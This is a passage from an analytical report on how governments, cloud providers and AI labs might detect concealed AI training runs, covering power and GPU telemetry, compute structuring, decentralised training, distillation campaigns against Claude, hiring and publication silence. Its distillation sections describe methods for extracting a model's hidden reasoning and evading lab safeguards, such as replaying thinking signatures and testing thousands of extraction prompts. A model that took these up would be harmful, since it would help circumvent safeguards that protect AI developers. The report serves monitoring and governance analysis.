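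Telemetry cannot show whether a run is concealed, because that depends on whom the tenant has told. The provider can compare the telemetry with the customer's stated purpose, and it has reason to question a customer who rented a cluster "for inference" but is clearly training on it. But many contracts do not require customers to state a purpose. CNAS (2026) noted in June that cloud providers had no binding obligation to share customer information with the government, so a provider that recognised a large foreign run could lawfully choose not to report it.

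### Who controls the instruments

Rahman and Tajdari's figures depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud provider can usually make sure of this, because it owns the hardware and runs the underlying operating system, while the tenant controls only its own software. Under contracts that give the tenant control of whole servers, including the operating system, the provider has to rely more on its network switches and power meters, which the tenant cannot alter.

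An outside inspector is in a weaker position, because the owner of the data centre supplies the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that someone with full control of a server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, including the H100. Rahman and Tajdari therefore require three safeguards before their method is used against an owner: the hardware must protect the counters, the chip must sign the readings, and the inspector must be able to check that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Nvidia's attestation service meets part of this need by checking a chip's firmware, but confirming that a chip is genuine and its firmware correct does not by itself guarantee that the readings an inspector receives came from that chip.

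Monfared and colleagues propose that an inspector send calculations to a chip and time how long it takes to return the results. A chip that is already busy takes longer. This could show that a supposedly idle cluster is in use, even if the owner controls all the software, but it would not show what the cluster is being used for.

Inspectors could also bring their own instruments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The optimiser's update was especially easy to recognise because the chip mostly moves data during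 that step and draws less power. However, the experiment used a single chip, and inspectors would need physical access to the machines and would probably have to be on site continuously.

A meter on the power supply of a whole rack or building would be less intrusive, but its signal would be much weaker and mixed with the power use of everything else there. The training rhythm also drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or develop faults. A search for one fixed frequency therefore loses the rhythm, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

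This method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations with two power readings a second, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 such observations, so a site with no training run would set off about three false alarms a day. The paper also combines a full day of observations, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the day. All these results come from simulated power data. The method detects any regular cycle, so other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger it.

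Inspectors can use their instruments only where the owner, or the owner's government, lets them in. Until a treaty provides for that access, the cloud provider is the only party outside the run that can take these measurements.

### Runs split among several providers

Rules that apply above a certain amount of computing give customers a reason to divide a large run among several accounts or companies, as some bank customers divide large deposits to avoid reports. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could still find such a run if they pooled their records. Their method has four steps:

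1. Each provider records the total operations, speed and network bandwidth of every large job.
2. It marks a job as potential training if any of the three is above a set level, and as training if all three are.
3. The providers or a central body collect each customer's marked jobs. They add up those that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
4. If the combined job exceeds the legal threshold, an inspector examines it.

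Seferis and Fist suggest marking jobs of 10^24 operations or more, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order. If a customer divided the example run of 3 × 10^26 operations equally among ten providers, each part would take 3 × 10^25, thirty times the marking threshold, and the providers' pooled records would add up to the full run. The method deliberately marks too many jobs because Seferis and Fist consider a missed run worse than an unnecessary inspection.

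The providers would have to share the times of each job, the amount of computing it used, its bandwidth, and the volume of data entering and leaving the cluster. They would also need a common identifier for each customer, which could be a pseudonym. They would not have to share anyone's code or training data. Seferis and Fist say that providers already collect most of these figures, and that the main obstacle is political, since providers in rival countries would have to cooperate.

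The argument rests mainly on the assumption that the parts of a run must exchange a lot of data. In ordinary training, each copy of the model sends out updates about as large as the model itself after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes (TB) per step, or 200,000 TB over 100,000 steps. Some training methods send about 500 times less data, which would still leave 400 TB. Seferis and Fist think this would stand out, because a training job normally has little reason to exchange data with the outside world and because the transfers would come at regular intervals. They identify one case in which their method fails, which is when the parts of the run can train almost independently and exchange almost no data.

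The paper's other assumptions are also open to question. It assumes that fewer than ten providers will be capable of frontier training, but none of the reported rentals to Chinese companies involved the largest American providers. Its method adds up jobs by customer, so two front companies would count as two customers unless identity checks revealed their common owner. It also assumes, more safely, that a developer must finish within about 18 months, because a run that takes three years or more would produce an outdated model. The paper argues from how training works, and nobody has yet tried the method on real records from competing providers.

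Power data might help link the parts of some training runs that are split across sites. If the sites wait for each other at every step, their power use rises and falls together. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes looking for this shared pattern in the measurements that grid operators already collect. The pattern would not appear if the sites synchronised only occasionally.

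### Training spread over many small sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one developer uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the computers. Both make detection harder, but a government or company that wants to hide a training run is more likely to use its own sites than volunteers' machines.

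*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer that spreads a run over many sites, each too small to need registration under the strictest treaty proposal. The simulation suggests that this could produce models above every compute threshold now in law or under discussion. It would cost considerably more than using one large cluster, and the extra cost grows with the number of sites. Rahman also doubts that monitoring internet traffic would reveal the network. If that is right, the case in which Seferis and Fist's method fails may be closer than they expected.

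The example run in the simulation is about 600 times larger than the largest published run of its kind, which produced a model of 73 billion parameters with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP, and the results could be too high or too low.

A developer that owns all its small sites has no cloud provider to classify the work or pool the records. Rahman recommends chip registration, whistleblower rewards and inspections instead. Some of these measures work better against a run spread across many sites, because it is less efficient and so needs more chips and more people. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that a developer could not count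 on all of them to stay silent. MIRI has also changed its draft treaty so that sites must register if they exceed a limit on memory as well as on computing power. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of evasion and require five times as many sites.

MIRI is defending its own treaty proposal here. Its confidence depends on governments having located most of the world's AI chips when the treaty begins, and there is currently no register of where those chips are.

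## Traffic to AI labs' own models

A developer that owns all its chips has no cloud provider to watch it, but it may still want training data from a stronger model abroad. To get it, the developer must send that model questions and save the answers, and the company that runs the model can record every question. AI labs can therefore see what a rival is trying to teach its next model, which chip sellers and data-centre owners seldom can.

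### Why collecting the data leaves a pattern

Labs commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and some sell tools that let customers do the same. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese lab has to hide its identity to use Claude.

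CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways to use a stronger model's answers:

- The developer has the stronger model invent tasks and solve them, then trains its own model to imitate the solutions.
- It extracts the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Many American labs hide this reasoning because it is so useful to imitators.
- It has the stronger model remove errors and duplicates from data it already holds.
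- It has the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts at hard problems, and uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

A developer can store outputs from a lab's model for months before training its own model to imitate them. Grades from a lab's model are more closely tied to a training run, because in reinforcement learning the developer's model learns from each round of grades before it makes its next attempts. A steady stream of grading requests may therefore mean that a run is in progress, though the developer could also be collecting grades to train its own grader.

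All four uses require many answers on a few subjects. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill and sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like data collection. An insurer using Claude to sort a million claims would also repeat one template at high volume, but it would normally use a few accounts in its own name and have little reason to ask for hidden reasoning. Anthropic has built classifiers to recognise attempts to extract reasoning, and separate tools to find accounts that act together.

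### From suspicious accounts to a named company

Chinese labs mostly reach American models through resellers known as transfer stations. The resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to access a model. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The network replaces accounts when Anthropic bans them.

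A transfer station can falsify the account's identity and network address, and it can hide the pattern of use by mixing it with other people's traffic. CNAS points out that it cannot hide the prompts, because the model needs them to produce an answer. Labs can therefore find it easier to recognise distillation than to identify who is behind it.

Anthropic attributes a campaign partly by linking accounts to one another. In DeepSeek's case, it found identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. To connect a group of accounts to a company, Anthropic compares network addresses and request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek, which raises a privacy question. In some cases, other companies had seen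 the same actors on their platforms.

Shared payment details are limited evidence that accounts belong to one customer, because they may identify only a reseller that pays for the accounts of many unrelated customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions. However, it has described the kinds of evidence it used but published little of the evidence itself, so outsiders cannot check whether it attributed the traffic to the right companies.

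### February 2026: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A programmer using a coding agent could reach that number in a few days, so most of these accounts may not have stood out individually.

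DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 exchanges with Claude. It asked Claude to imagine and write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, and to grade answers against a rubric for reinforcement learning. It also asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects.

Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges, through hundreds of accounts. The accounts were of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Moonshot targeted skills in coding, data analysis, computer vision, tool use and computer operation. Later it also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

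MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, nearly four fifths of the total, and focused on coding and tool use. Anthropic noticed this campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

An observer could learn from this that MiniMax was still gathering data, so its model was probably unfinished, and that it wanted the model to write software and operate tools. The observer could also learn that MiniMax's engineers were following Anthropic's releases closely and could change their data collection in a day. The case is the best public example of a company detecting part of a foreign training effort before the resulting model was released.

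But MiniMax was easier to identify than a secret project would be. Anthropic confirmed the attribution by comparing the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product roadmap, which a hidden project would not have. Anthropic also did not name the model or say how long before its release it had noticed the campaign. A warning a week before launch would come too late to affect the run, while one several months earlier might give a government time to look for the chips.

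### September 2026: seven labs

Anthropic next accused Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of extracting Claude's responses. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that, in a June letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 accounts. The September report, which names seven labs and gives totals for five of them, covers an overlapping period, so its figures cannot be added to the letter's.

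| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |
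| SenseTime and MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The daily averages assume that the Alibaba and Moonshot figures cover all three months. DeepSeek moves ahead of Moonshot by daily average. Its figure for two weeks in July is about 80 times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to it in the whole February disclosure, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one exchange per account every 100 seconds, day and night. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 exchanges a day, which is light use for one person. A limit on each account's volume might have slowed Alibaba's traffic but would not have affected Xiaomi's.

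Each of Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. A repeated instruction like this is fairly easy to search for. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. This traffic is harder to recognise because real customers ask about many subjects in their own words, so it lacks the repeated prompts and narrow targets that gave away earlier campaigns.

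Claude returns a "thinking signature" that lets later requests refer to its hidden reasoning without displaying it. Moonshot and DeepSeek then saved these signatures and, in new sessions, got Claude to turn them back into the full text of the reasoning. This stood out because ordinary customers have little reason to do it. Another lab, which Anthropic does not name, tested more than 12,000 ways of extracting the reasoning, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Such testing could serve as an early warning of a campaign.

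Xiaomi replayed its customers' past conversations through Claude to produce training data. Most of this traffic began near the end of a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect the conversations. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from other labs' models. It first tried Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model because their safeguards were weaker.

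SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that log their users' conversations with Claude. When transcripts are resold this way, Anthropic sees only the original users, not the buyer. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The reseller offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers from this that the service is meant to harvest conversations, but a reseller might also choose to sell only the models its customers cannot buy directly.

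### What other companies see

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported such traffic. In a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House Select Committee on the CCP, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI also described evasion methods that changed in response to its defences. According to CNAS, Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign to extract reasoning but did not explicitly name the actor.

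These companies see different parts of the same activity. A developer can split its queries to an OpenAI model among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so that each company has only some of the requests. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon receives the request and promises not to share prompts or answers with Anthropic. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which forward requests to many models, may know who the customer is but can send the requests to the lab under their own credentials. A developer can also run free routing software on its own machines, and then no outside company has the records the labs lack.

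Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has begun to support such sharing among its members, but as of June 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, was not a member. Antitrust concerns also slow sharing between competitors, as does uncertainty about the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. The Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unsettled whether this covers routine sharing across an industry.

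CNAS proposes official guidance on both laws, and a shared database of hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Labs could compare these codes to find prompts they had both received, without showing each other the text. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, so labs would have to hash the fixed part of a template or use a method that gives similar codes to similar texts. Neither method would help much with forwarded customer questions, which have no common template.

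Sharing information between labs improves detection but makes it harder to judge how well one lab's report corroborates another's. A second lab's report is strong support if that lab reached the same conclusion independently, but much weaker support if it started from the first lab's list of suspicious accounts.

### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's second disclosure, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI made similar accusations. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Anthropic's report names five of the six. This overlap only modestly corroborates Anthropic's findings, because Anthropic shares them with the authorities.

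The agencies make three recommendations to American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Signs include new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and personal subscriptions with the throughput of a large business.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, so that the data are worth less.
3. Share intelligence among model developers, cloud platforms and routing services.

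Altered answers are the most contentious of these. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false positive would give an ordinary customer worse answers, with no way to know. Altered answers may also have little effect on the intended targets, since the agencies report that Chinese developers check answer quality to detect such defences.

The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly distilled, and this detail makes it possible to test the claims. According to the agencies, DeepSeek drew on twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The developers' release dates for the models on the list are as follows:

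| Model on the list | Public release | Could DeepSeek have used it for the original V3 or R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini; April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Possibly |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | No |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No |
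| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No, and after the stated period |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No, and after the stated period |

At most three of the twelve models were publicly available in time. The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" loosely to include later versions, since DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May. That would explain why Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews are included, but not Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 unless the stated period is also wrong.

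MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and run, so using it requires no false account.

These errors suggest that the agencies merged records of different campaigns without checking the dates, so the advisory is poor evidence about which data went into which model. A government trying to date a hidden run from such a list could be wrong by most of a year. The companies could still be guilty, since DeepSeek, for example, could have used GPT-4o for R1 and queried Sonnet 4.5 for something later.

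The claim that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to make its flagship model, Kimi K3, also needs care. The White House technology official Michael Kratsios made the allegation in July, as reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Researchers quickly pointed to the lack of public evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The agencies repeated the allegation in September. Anthropic's report two days later does not support it, because most of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed went to Opus, and the only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes is Zhipu's. Anthropic presents only some of what it found, so the claim may still be true.

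### How China replied, and how much distillation explains

The accused companies have said little. None of the six in the advisory answered The Next Web's request for comment. After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a question sent outside office hours, according to 林's *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Their silence is weak evidence for or against the accusations, since a company facing possible sanctions has reason not to discuss its training data.

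China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations groundless on 9 September and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique used throughout the industry and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. China had also insisted in July that its AI progress was its own, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

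The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses it too. But many Chinese developers publish their models for others to download and use, while Anthropic forbids access from China. The ministry's comparison also leaves out the false accounts, the stolen keys and the customers whose questions went to another company without their knowledge.

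The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. The American agencies call it the "core" of the six companies' development. Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports export controls, says their advances depend on it "in significant part". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who dismisses the allegations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime appeared on Anthropic's list less than three months later.

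The best argument for a large effect is that capable companies in a very competitive market keep paying for the data. CNAS adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", and that Epoch AI found that distillation clearly improved publicly available models on some benchmarks. CNAS also cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. It compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1.

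A third of the February total would be 8 to 21 times the size of R1's data, so CNAS overstates the difference when it concludes that even a third exceeds that data by "orders of magnitude". The three labs' shares were also unequal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set. The volumes for MiniMax, and later for Alibaba, are large, but the February figures do not show that DeepSeek built its models mainly from Claude's answers.

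Nobody outside the companies can currently settle the question. A proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that analysts have neither the original model nor the data, and that the runs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on software and science benchmarks than on abstract puzzles, but that pattern could result from either distillation or a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills.

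### From queries to a training run

Even a perfect record of the queries says little about the size of the run they feed. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain up to 3.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If Alibaba trained a model with 100 billion active parameters once on all of this text, the computation would take

6 × 100 billion × 3.8 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

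This is less than 1% of the example run. If the roughly 2,400 chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia were H100s, they could do it in about a month. But Alibaba could also mix the same text into a pretraining run a hundred times larger without changing the traffic to Claude. The traffic from the largest distillation campaign on record is therefore consistent with either a small cluster or an enormous one.

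DeepSeek's technical report gave $5.6 million as the price of the chip time for V3's final training run. The agencies call this figure misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data, but paying more for data would not change the number of chips in that run or the FLOP they performed.

The queries don't reveal where the training chips are. An IP address in Singapore or Japan may belong to a reseller's server, and even a developer's real address shows only where it collects the models' answers. Engineers can then carry the saved answers to a training site on a hard drive.

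Labs may learn more about a training run when its engineers ask the lab's model for help. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Such requests could include the number of machines, the type of chip and the progress of the training. Alibaba's campaign covered kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a particular kind of chip. Kernels for Huawei processors differ from those for Nvidia processors, so these requests might show which hardware a developer uses. Anthropic has not published such details.

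Some of this information comes from people who never meant to contact an American company. An employee of a Chinese technology company gave the full specifications and strategic objectives of a flagship AI programme to what the employee thought was DeepSeek, and DeepSeek relayed them to Claude. An engineer at a secret state site could have exposed the site in the same way by asking a Chinese chatbot about a failing cluster. Now that Anthropic has publicly described the practice, careful organisations will probably keep such questions on their own machines.

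Stronger defences may also reduce what labs can see. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning and asks suspicious customers to verify their identity, which gives distillers more reason to buy transcripts from third parties, as SenseTime did. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop the trade at all. A lab may sometimes learn more by watching a campaign than by blocking it immediately, but the rival collects more data in the meantime.

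A developer can avoid this kind of detection by never querying an American lab's servers. It can write its own training data, or download a Chinese model already trained on Claude's outputs and distil that model on its own computers. Either way, American labs would have no record of the work.

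## Hiring, departures and silence in the research literature

A developer that writes its own training data still needs experienced engineers. It usually has to take them from other companies or institutes, whose managers then know they have left.

### What employers and recruiters can see

An employer learns of resignations first. If six of the engineers who run a company's training clusters leave within a month and none will name their new employer, the company can guess that someone is assembling a team, but it can seldom guess the team's purpose. A recruiter may know more, because the client has to say how many people it wants, what skills they need, and where they will work. The client can still hide behind a front company, as some chip buyers do.

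People describe their own careers on professional networks such as LinkedIn. Business-intelligence firms such as Revelio Labs and Lightcast collect online profiles and job advertisements and sell the data. An analyst could search this data for people with a rare skill who changed jobs at about the same time, or who stopped updating their profiles. But the data on China is limited. LinkedIn closed its service there in 2023, and the Chinese recruitment sites with better records are subject to the Chinese government's authority.

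Job advertisements can reveal details of a planned computing cluster. For example, one seeking engineers to keep 10,000 Ascend chips running in Inner Mongolia would give the make of chip, the rough cluster size and the location, perhaps months before training began. But companies also advertise jobs they never fill, and some exaggerate their plans to impress candidates or investors. A state project could avoid advertising by transferring staff from government institutes. Nobody has publicly described a concealed training run that came to light through a job advertisement.

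The number of specialists a project hires is also a poor guide to how much computing it will use. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted the people credited on DeepSeek's papers. The company listed 86 authors for its first language model in January 2024 and 148 researchers and engineers for V3 that December. At six operations per parameter per token, the published model sizes and token counts imply about 8 × 10^23 FLOP for the first model and 3.3 × 10^24 for V3. The number of people credited grew by about 70%, while the computation roughly quadrupled.

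The example run is about 90 times larger than V3's. It would need more people to replace failed parts and keep the network stable, but far fewer than 90 times as many. Someone who noticed 150 specialists leaving for an unnamed employer could reasonably conclude that the employer meant to train a serious model, but could not tell whether it had 2,000 chips or 100,000.

### Flyorov's letter

The classic case of detecting a secret project because scientists stopped publishing comes from the Second World War. In December 1938, scientists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, feared that Nazi Germany would use it to build a bomb and asked his colleagues to keep their results secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to delay a paper, according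 to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

Szilard and his friends won support for their plan from physicists in Britain and the United States. They also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results, and the plan collapsed. Publication continued fairly freely for another year, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's account of the bomb project. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed about fission. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the disappearance of atomic papers to the end of 1940.

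In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. American physicists did not respond. The bookseller J. F. Ptak quotes a recollection, passed on by the American weapons scientist Herbert York, that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

Flyorov then joined the air force as a lieutenant but kept up with uranium research in his spare time, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. He found that recent American, British and German journals contained no reference to fission (Pais, 1990, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*). Flyorov concluded that these countries had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb.

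He wrote first to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. After getting no answer, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942, complaining that officials had ignored his earlier letters and asking for a meeting on nuclear research.

Flyorov was right about Britain and the United States, but his letter may have had little effect. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Igor Golovin, who later worked as Kurchatov's assistant, thought only that it "may have played some role". The historian David Holloway said in a 2018 interview published by the museum that the spy John Cairncross had already given Moscow a secret British report on the bomb by October 1941. Stalin ordered a feasibility study on 28 September 1942, after more intelligence about German work arrived.

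The inference was also less reliable than its success suggests. German physicists fell silent too, but Germany decided not to pursue a bomb seriously, and Holloway cites an estimate that its whole project involved about 1,000 people. Flyorov could not have distinguished that effort from the far larger American one by reading journals. Physicists in the United States began censoring themselves well over a year before President Roosevelt told his advisers to go ahead in October 1941, so the same inference in late 1940 would have been premature.

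Soviet physicists had largely stopped publishing on fission as well. The German invasion of June 1941 halted most of their uranium research, and Kurchatov went to the Black Sea to protect ships from magnetic mines. An American who suspected a Soviet bomb project because of his silence in early 1942 would have been wrong.

### Why silence means less in AI

Flyorov was watching a small field in which people normally published quickly, and he knew it well enough to recognise whose papers were missing. Researchers in several countries stopped publishing within a short period. Even so, the silence could have had an innocent explanation, since physicists everywhere were moving to radar and other military work during the war.

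AI research is much larger, and many of its best-paid researchers already publish little. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publication records to US Census employment data. Researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001, so pay is usually the obvious explanation for a sudden move to an employer that publishes little.

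Suppose a hidden project hired 200 people from a pool of 42,000 and all of them stopped publishing. If 5% of the others also stopped that year for ordinary reasons, a list of newly silent researchers would contain about 2,300 people, only about one in eleven of whom would work on the project. An analyst could narrow the list by looking for close colleagues who stopped together, but the narrower list could still include staff at ordinary start-ups, whose founders often bring their colleagues with them and say nothing until they have a product.

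Outsiders may learn more when a Chinese researcher stops publishing than when an American one does. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's culture of releasing open models may encourage publication, whereas leading American researchers increasingly work in "secretive frontier labs". A Chinese academic who stops publishing may therefore be giving up a chance of promotion. Outsiders would lose this advantage if Chinese labs became as secretive as American ones.

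Gaps between papers are also long compared with a training run. DeepSeek published its R1 paper in January 2025 and its next major model paper, on V3.2, that December. It could have completed the 90-day example run three times in between without seeming unusually quiet.

### What the DeepSeek studies found

Zegart and Johnston's study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, is the most detailed public attempt to trace the staff of one Chinese lab. They looked up the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five major papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications. It had profiles for 211 of them and listed employers or universities for 201. Their *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, published in June 2026 by the Hoover Institution and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

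| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of these researchers have no recorded affiliation outside China, so American employers and universities probably have no files on them. Records on the others are sparse and scattered. In the first study, 31 of the 49 researchers with US ties had spent just one year in the country. The 49 had been at 65 American institutions in 26 states, none of which had hosted more than three of them. Zegart and Johnston conclude that "no single institution had good visibility" into the exchange as a whole.

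Most researchers who leave China and return also do so before an investigator would take an interest in them. In the 2026 update, 70.3% of the internationally mobile researchers ended up in China, and the length of their stay in the United States did not predict whether they returned. An American university might know that a postdoctoral researcher had gone back to Beijing, but it would have no particular reason to know about the researcher's job at a secret cluster five years later.

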